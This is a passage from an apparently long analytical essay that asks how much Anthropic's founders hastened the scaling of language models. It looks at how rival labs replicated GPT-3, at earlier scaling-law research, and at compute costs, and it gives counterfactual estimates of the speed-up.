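One OpenAI researcher, Geoffrey Irving, did take the case for scaling to a rival, but he was not one of Anthropic's founders. Irving had led OpenAI's early project on human feedback for language models before he moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language" hypothesis, the idea that language alone could take AI a very long way.

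Irving told Cottier that DeepMind's scale-up, which was meant for safety research, had begun soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 was public, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Hao also says GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into the work. The memo prepared DeepMind to react, and the GPT-3 demonstration got it more computing power. It's hard to say how much each contributed, but DeepMind was the only rival known to have had both, and it was also the fastest.

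Irving's move shows that people can spread this kind of knowledge by changing jobs, and that OpenAI's ideas about scale were spreading outside the company more than a year before the Anthropic group left. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020. Training was finished or nearly finished when OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December, so nothing that happened at Anthropic could have helped.

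The same is broadly true of the other models in the first table. None of Anthropic's founders co-wrote the HyperCLOVA or PanGu-α papers, and throughout the period they were working at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. They influenced these projects mainly through what they had published at OpenAI. Researchers at different laboratories may also have advised one another privately, but Cottier found no case in which anyone had leaked or stolen such a model.

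### Google, Meta and China

Hao writes that Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with their own Transformer. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the computing power of its separate language projects and train one giant model. According to Hao, Google's leaders didn't act on this proposal until ChatGPT frightened them two and a half years later.

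That account is hard to reconcile with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google published in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3 and clearly better. Google's leaders may have been willing to pay for a very large experiment but reluctant to reorganise the company around one model or sell it. Turc recalled that worries about misuse were the main reason Google didn't release its language models, and said the managers above her were sincere about those worries. Google was slower than OpenAI to turn its models into products, but its researchers knew how to train them.

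Meta's leaders were even less interested. According to Hao, after GPT-3 researchers there asked for the resources to build large language models and didn't get them, so they put together computing power on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale and didn't think it would lead to real scientific progress.

Chinese companies moved early but, Hao writes, treated large models as one research project among many. After PanGu-α, the hardware maker Inspur published Yuan 1.0 in October 2021, with 245 billion parameters and slightly more training compute than GPT-3. Baidu followed in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, at 260 billion parameters. The three models appeared within nine months, but none of the companies reorganised itself around large models until ChatGPT showed that such models could attract customers.

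### What Meta's replica revealed

OPT-175B is the best test of what the GPT-3 paper left out, because Meta tried to copy GPT-3 rather than improve on it. The team kept a public logbook of the work. Producing the model took 78 days, and the training run took only 33 of them. The other 45 days show how much work remained for a well-funded team that already had the design, the settings and Nvidia's software.

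But missing code was probably not the main obstacle. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had released its training software, Meta would have finished two weeks sooner (range: one to six weeks), and EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time, would have saved about two months. A large company could write its own software fairly quickly, and Anthropic did so too.

Cottier at first counted OPT-175B as a successful copy of GPT-3 because its accuracy on 14 tests was on average about 2% lower. Commenters on his study said practitioners often complained that it was much worse in practice. Cottier agreed that he probably shouldn't have called it a successful replication, and in January 2023 he added a note accepting that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3.

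The comparison may be partly unfair to Meta, because OpenAI kept improving the versions of GPT-3 that it sold, and people in 2022 may have been comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the one in the 2020 paper. But on most of the tests, Meta's researchers had compared their results with the original GPT-3 figures and found them close, so the tests may have missed what users noticed. If OPT-175B was worse than the original GPT-3, then choices that the paper didn't fully describe, such as how to clean the data or handle problems during training, affected quality as well as cost. This is the best evidence from outside OpenAI that its unwritten knowledge was valuable, although Gopher is the best evidence that a strong laboratory could do without it.

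### Why these delays measure imitation

All these teams knew that GPT-3 worked before they finished their own models, and most of them probably knew before they started. The gaps in the first table therefore measure how long the teams took to imitate GPT-3. They don't show when Google or DeepMind would have built such a model if OpenAI never had. Cottier's separate guess about that, six months with a range of one to eighteen months, rests on much weaker evidence than his dates.

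Most of the delay before a lab imitates a model is also spent on things other than building it. Meta published OPT-175B two years after GPT-3 and about four months after finishing its training. Subtracting those four months and the 78 days of work puts the start of the project around the end of October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3 was published. That wait fits Hao's account of uninterested leaders and borrowed computers much better than it fits a long struggle to work out OpenAI's secrets.

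The cost of compute explains much of the rest. Students had copied GPT-2 in about six months, but GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train. EleutherAI got its chips free from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need, but it still ran short and stopped at 20 billion parameters. BigScience depended on about €3 million of computing time from French research agencies. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that appeared within months of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in 2022, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and ran on chips up to six times as cost-effective. Small developers could therefore afford to copy OpenAI's image model quickly, without waiting for a sponsor or a fall in prices as they had to with GPT-3.

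Secrecy lengthened some of the lags. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A member of OpenAI's staff confirmed that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper, but played down the effect because the delay lasted only months. If Cottier's low-confidence guess that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 is right, DeepMind completed Gopher 14 months after OpenAI completed GPT-3, and the seven months before OpenAI published its paper would account for half of that gap.

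The cost of matching GPT-3 kept falling after the first copies appeared. DeepMind's correction of the scaling laws in March 2022 reduced the compute needed. Cottier put the saving at about two-thirds, somewhat more than the corrected version of DeepMind's formula implies. By his figures, the final training run for such a model would have cost just under $1 million on rented chips by late 2022, or about $300,000 for a company with its own chips. He estimated that OpenAI's run had cost $12 million.

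## Would large language models have been scaled up without them?

The teams that matched GPT-3 within a year or two already knew that it worked. How much Anthropic's founders changed depends on how long another team would have taken to reach the same result if the first team never had. This independent discovery lag is harder to measure than the time other teams took to match GPT-3.

The lag depends on which alternative history one considers. OpenAI might have carried on without these researchers but with Radford and Sutskever still there. OpenAI might never have tried to scale language models. Or the founders might have built GPT-3 and then stayed at OpenAI in 2021. Evidence about one of these histories is often little help in judging the others.

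### The formulas were almost there

Two years before Kaplan and McCandlish's paper, a team at Baidu had measured how errors fall as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took large datasets from four fields and trained networks on larger and larger portions of each, roughly doubling the amount every time. For most of the tasks, they searched for the best size of network at each step. The experiments used about 50 years' worth of time on graphics chips. In every field, the error followed a power law:

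error = α × D^(−β)

D is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants that depend on the task. The larger β is, the more an increase in data helps.

| Task | β | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 51% |

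Kaplan's team later found a 20% fall for language, so Baidu's figures were in the right range. Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the error at every size of dataset but barely changed β. This was an argument for spending money on scale, because a better design gave a one-off gain while more data kept lowering the error.

The Baidu team used LSTMs and similar networks, not Transformers, and their word-level models had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. They had no formula for compute, though they suggested that companies could use such curves to estimate the compute needed for a given accuracy. They also asked what model size suits a given amount of data, and found that their simplest word-level models needed about five times the parameters for ten times the data. Kaplan and colleagues asked the broader question of how to divide a fixed amount of compute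 between model size and data.

A group from MIT and other universities came closer in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied the model and the data together and fitted one formula to all the results. With N for the number of parameters, its core is

error ≈ a / D^α + b / N^β + c

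The formula has a penalty for too little data, a penalty for too small a model, and an irreducible error, c. DeepMind's formula took the same form in 2022. The earlier paper also included a correction for models so small, or datasets so limited, that the model can only guess.

They tested the formula by fitting it to small models and predicting the errors of larger ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they fitted it to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images. Their predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average. In a similar test on Wikipedia text, the average difference was 0.5%.

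They even worked out how to save compute. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so they looked for the smallest product that gives a chosen error. The answer is the point where

α × a / D^α = β × b / N^β

At that point, adding 1% to the data reduces the error as much as adding 1% to the model. The university group was ahead of Kaplan and McCandlish in including a term for irreducible error, which was missing from Kaplan and McCandlish's first formulas.

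But Rosenfeld and colleagues had tried it only on small language models. Their largest had 41 million parameters and their largest text dataset had 100 million words, while OpenAI used up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens. They gave the condition for efficient training but didn't turn it into a plan for a large language model. Kaplan's team supplied measurements on Transformers and varied web text, a formula that linked loss directly to compute, and specific advice on how to use more compute.

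The independent discovery lag for the basic idea of a scaling law was about zero, because other people had already published it. People who understood it were also moving to other companies. Of the nine people who wrote the Baidu study, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou went on to co-write Google's T5 paper, Mostofa Patwary worked on Megatron-LM at Nvidia, and Heewoo Jun joined OpenAI. If Kaplan had stayed in physics, OpenAI could still have drawn on this work, though it would perhaps have been less confident in extrapolating to a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

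### Larger models before GPT-3

Other companies were already building larger language models than GPT-2.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena, a chatbot | Google | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
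| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

Brown and colleagues estimated that Google had used 382 petaflop/s-days of compute to train the largest version of T5, about a tenth of GPT-3's total. Google had also prepared about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web text for T5, more than the 570 gigabytes of filtered Common Crawl text that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

The size of the largest model grew about elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3. But that trend starts with OpenAI's own GPT-2, and Nvidia based Megatron-LM on it. Between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, the largest size only doubled in five months. At that slower pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion around June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3.

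These dates are rough, since each trend is based on two models. They are more useful for estimating what would have happened without Anthropic's founders than without OpenAI's whole scaling programme. Radford and Sutskever would probably still have produced something like GPT-2 without the founders, and Nvidia and Microsoft could still have built larger versions of it. If there had been no GPT-2, the other companies might have started later or worked on other kinds of model.

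It's also possible that other labs would have stopped scaling. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that before GPT-3, he had taken the results of T5, Meena, Turing-NLG and similar models as a sign that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. He had expected further growth to be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. If someone that interested in scaling read the evidence this way, a manager responsible for a budget might well have done the same.

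### Rivals with the chips but not the belief

OpenAI's main rivals could have afforded to train GPT-3. Gwern pointed out that it took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program (3,640 petaflop/s-days against 1,860). He put the cost of training at around $5 million, and Ben Cottier later estimated more than twice that, but either sum was small for Google.

He said this was because the rivals "lack a vision". He thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, was too concerned with near-term products. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by inventing algorithms for separate abilities, one at a time, and then combining them. It would pay for scale once it had a promising algorithm for a hard problem, as it had with Go, but it didn't expect a simple text predictor to become generally intelligent just by growing. OpenAI had less money and fewer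 people, so he thought it needed to bet on something its competitors didn't believe.

AlphaGo Zero is evidence for both sides. It shows that DeepMind had enough compute for something like GPT-3 in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer. But DeepMind didn't try for more than two years, although it could have. If money had been the only obstacle, the discovery would have come earlier. Gwern suggests that even the older recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute and data, although they would have cost more to train.

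A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are we in an AI overhang* questioned whether Google had held back. The commenter asked why Google, which had invented the Transformer, wouldn't already have trained such models in private, especially after the shock of GPT-2, and argued that a company close to human-level AI would have good reasons to keep quiet. The commenter also wondered whether engineers might have to learn to train a model of 100 billion parameters before they could train one of a trillion, which would rule out large jumps in size.

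By Geoffrey Irving's account, DeepMind had started to scale up before GPT-3 was public, though outsiders could not see it. This suggests that DeepMind did not need GPT-3 to change its mind. But Irving had brought the argument for scale with him from OpenAI. His account therefore suggests that DeepMind would have acted soon even if OpenAI had lost Amodei and his colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence of what DeepMind would have done if it had never hired anyone from OpenAI's scaling programme.

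OpenAI would probably have kept building larger models without Amodei, though perhaps in the smaller steps that some of his colleagues preferred. That depends mostly on whether enough people there would still have believed in scale without the founders. Gwern names Sutskever alongside Amodei as a believer, and quotes him saying that progress in neural networks had needed conviction as well as data and compute. Sutskever was senior enough to argue for a large model, and Altman wanted to take a big gamble anyway.

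### Would anyone else have paid for it?

Amodei's group justified scaling partly by arguing that another company would soon do it if they didn't. Karen Hao's book is the fullest challenge to this view. She spoke to a Chinese AI researcher who thought no team in his country could have raised $1 billion, let alone ten times more, for a technology whose form and use nobody could yet describe. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors put "unqualified sums" into scaling only after ChatGPT. She thinks scaling before then required OpenAI's wealthy backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

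Her evidence is strongest for spending in the billions. Google's leaders turned down Jeff Dean's proposal to pool compute even after they had seen GPT-3, so they seem unlikely to have approved it without that example. But a company could match GPT-3 for much less. Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia's largest model both came out before ChatGPT. These models show that tens of millions of dollars were available before the rush that followed ChatGPT. But the companies had already seen GPT-3, so their models don't prove that they would have built one on that scale first.

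Hao's argument also implies that OpenAI as a company had a larger effect on history than Anthropic's founders did. If few people could have raised money as Altman did, OpenAI might have scaled up language models without Amodei, who would have struggled to do it elsewhere.

Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic, goes further. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He thinks that without the rapid growth to GPT-2 and beyond, Microsoft might not have invested, which would have left OpenAI without the computers for GPT-3. In his view, OpenAI might even have collapsed, because it was spending heavily on researchers working on several unprofitable projects.

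Each step is possible, but the whole sequence is less likely than any one step. Suppose there was a 50% chance that GPT-2 would have been delayed without the founders, a 30% chance that the delay would have lost OpenAI the Microsoft deal, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then have found no other backer. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the chance of losing the deal shouldn't be high, because Microsoft's chief executive favoured the investment before the demonstration for Bill Gates.

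Ellen also writes that training on a library-sized collection of text was unheard of, which is wrong given the size of the collection Google had made for T5. His claim that Google avoided copyrighted material is too broad, since ordinary web pages are usually under copyright too, but he may be right that Google was more careful about pirated books.

Ellen sometimes considers a different alternative, in which the researchers see GPT-1, decide that scaling is too dangerous and try to stop it. That would have changed more than their absence, because they would have actively opposed scaling. But he expects that OpenAI would have pushed them out. He compares them to Timnit Gebru. She lost her job as a Google researcher over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google went on to build one called PaLM.

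### Why copying quickly is different from discovering quickly

When other teams imitate a result quickly, it shows that they had the skill and money to do so once they knew the answer. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the greatest secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all. Scientists approach a problem differently when they know it has a solution, and Wiener thought they were then "some 50%" of the way to solving it.

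A laboratory's confidence that scaling will work can decide whether it funds a large model. Suppose it would gain $40 million from a model like GPT-3 if scaling works and nothing if it doesn't. The most it should pay for the attempt is $40 million multiplied by the chance of success. Tom Brown gave the forecast for GPT-3 a 60% chance, which would justify spending up to $24 million, well above the estimated $12 million for the final run. A rival that gives it a 20% chance would spend at most $8 million, so it would turn the project down. After GPT-3 comes out, the rival's estimate might rise to 90%, which would justify spending up to $36 million. Its engineers could then finish within months, with the same skill and chips and at the same cost as before.

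The calculation also shows how the discovery could happen without OpenAI. As computing gets cheaper, even a doubtful laboratory will eventually try scaling up. By Cottier's estimates, the cost of the final run fell from $12 million to $1.7 million in about two years, halving every eight and a half months.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of success | Most it would pay | Wait until the price falls that far |
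|---|---|---|
| 60% | $24 million | None |
| 20% | $8 million | 5 months |
| 5% | $2 million | 22 months |
| 1% | $0.4 million | 42 months |

The $40 million figure is invented, and the price trend comes from two uncertain estimates. Part of the saving came from better software for large models, which fewer people would have written if nobody had been training them. If the price had taken twice as long to halve, every wait in the table would double. Rivals' opinions would also have changed during the wait, since the results from a 17-billion-parameter model could have encouraged them or put them off.

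Still, the table shows why reasonable people disagree so much. Google and DeepMind had the chips and engineers either way, but lowering their managers' confidence in scaling from 20% to 1% adds three years to the wait. Cottier's guess that another developer would have got there in about six months would be right if somebody was already nearly convinced that scaling would work, and Ellen's "few years" would be right if nearly everyone thought it was a waste of money.

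There is some evidence that many did. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that researchers had mostly scorned the GPT-3 paper as a huge expense for modest gains. But what most researchers think is a poor guide to what the most ambitious laboratory will do. Only one organisation with enough money had to believe in scaling, and DeepMind was already preparing to train Gopher while others were still dismissive.

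Even if rivals took a long time to copy GPT-3, that doesn't prove they would have taken a long time to develop such a model on their own either. Once GPT-3 existed, a rival could no longer be first and could often pay to use OpenAI's model instead. This may partly explain Meta's two-year delay. Its researchers might have found it easier to get the chips if there had been no GPT-3 to rent and Meta could still have been first.

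### How much time did the founders save?

The speed-up is the time between when the first team reached a result and when the next team would have reached it. If the next team would have built a model like GPT-3 in March 2022, OpenAI's May 2020 model brought such models forward by 22 months.

Without the founders, the next team to scale up language models might have been the rest of OpenAI. The delay would have been the shorter of two waits, one for OpenAI without them and one for an outside laboratory. In the next table, the waits for an outside laboratory come from the calculation above, and the waits for OpenAI without the founders are assumptions. Three months would mean that OpenAI followed much the same plan with less experienced people, 12 months would allow for one more model between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 24 months would mean that OpenAI used its chips for robotics or games first.

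| Assumption | OpenAI without the founders | First outside laboratory | Speed-up from the founders | Speed-up from OpenAI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 months later | 5 months later | 3 months | 5 months |
| Middle | 12 months later | 22 months later | 12 months | 22 months |
| Long | 24 months later | 42 months later | 24 months | 42 months |

The founders can't have sped up the scaling of language models by more than the time the first outside laboratory would have needed to do it. If OpenAI would have taken 24 months longer without them but DeepMind only five, the founders sped it up by five months. Evidence about Google and DeepMind therefore sets an upper limit on the founders' effect, even though it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without them.

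The short and middle rows look more plausible than the long one. If model sizes had kept growing as they did before GPT-3, they would have reached 175 billion parameters in 2021. Sutskever and Radford were still at OpenAI, and Microsoft's chips were on their way. The long row is right only if neither OpenAI nor any other well-funded laboratory would have tried scaling up language models for two years, even as the cost of trying fell sharply.

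Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of when another team would have matched GPT-3. A team that started from Baidu's findings or the university group's formula, instead of OpenAI's faulty advice, might have matched it with a 50-billion-parameter model trained on more text. That smaller model might have attracted less attention.

A delay in GPT-3 also would not have delayed everything that followed by the same amount. A team that started 22 months later could have bought about six times as much compute for the same money and begun with a stronger model than GPT-3, so it would have made up some of the lost time. But GPT-3 helped bring people and investment into the field, and those would have arrived later too. Nobody has shown which effect would have been larger.

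### Dividing the months among several people

Even if the founders together brought GPT-3 forward by 12 months, dividing the 12 months among them wouldn't necessarily show what each person changed.

Suppose a project has three leaders, any one of whom could keep it on course alone. If one leaves, the model comes out one month late. If all three leave, it comes out 12 months late. Each leader made a difference of one month, and those three months add up to only a quarter of their joint effect. Nobody is responsible for the other nine months, in the sense that no single resignation would have caused that delay.

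The sum can also come out too large. Suppose the project needed Radford's model, Brown's software, Amodei's plan and Altman's money, and losing any one of them would have delayed it by 12 months. Crediting each person with 12 months gives a total of 48, although the whole project was only 12 months ahead. This is why the biographers of two colleagues can each truthfully write that something wouldn't have happened on time without their subject.

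The belief in scale at OpenAI was closer to the first case. Amodei, Sutskever and Altman all wanted a very large model, for different reasons, so without any one of them the other two would still have wanted it. The insistence on using all ten thousand chips at once was closer to the second, if Hao is right that Amodei argued for it against colleagues who preferred smaller steps. If so, his personal effect was mostly to save the time those smaller steps would have taken. A single intermediate model might have delayed the very large one by six months or a year, or by less if DeepMind had built one first.

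Forecasting and engineering fall somewhere between these cases. Kaplan shared the forecasting with McCandlish, and Brown worked on the large models with several colleagues. Losing any one of them might have delayed the work by weeks or a few months, but losing them all at once, just before the training run, could have delayed it much longer.

### If they had stayed at OpenAI in 2021

The founders' departure made little difference to the copies of GPT-3, but it may have hastened the release of ChatGPT. Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release it in late 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, without publishing any technique or releasing a product, Anthropic helped set off the rush of money that Hao describes.

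Gwern compares ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a space race. In a later note on his 2022 predictions, he calls his failure to foresee this effect the most important thing he got wrong, and adds that without ChatGPT the shock might have come with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. In that case, the rivalry with Anthropic brought the rush forward by less than four months, or not at all if OpenAI would have released ChatGPT that autumn anyway.

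The limit would be looser if the public had needed something other than a more capable model. Gwern suggests that Claude 3's personality might have met that need. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, more than 15 months after ChatGPT. But if the founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been no Claude 3, and they might have given one of OpenAI's models a similar personality sooner.
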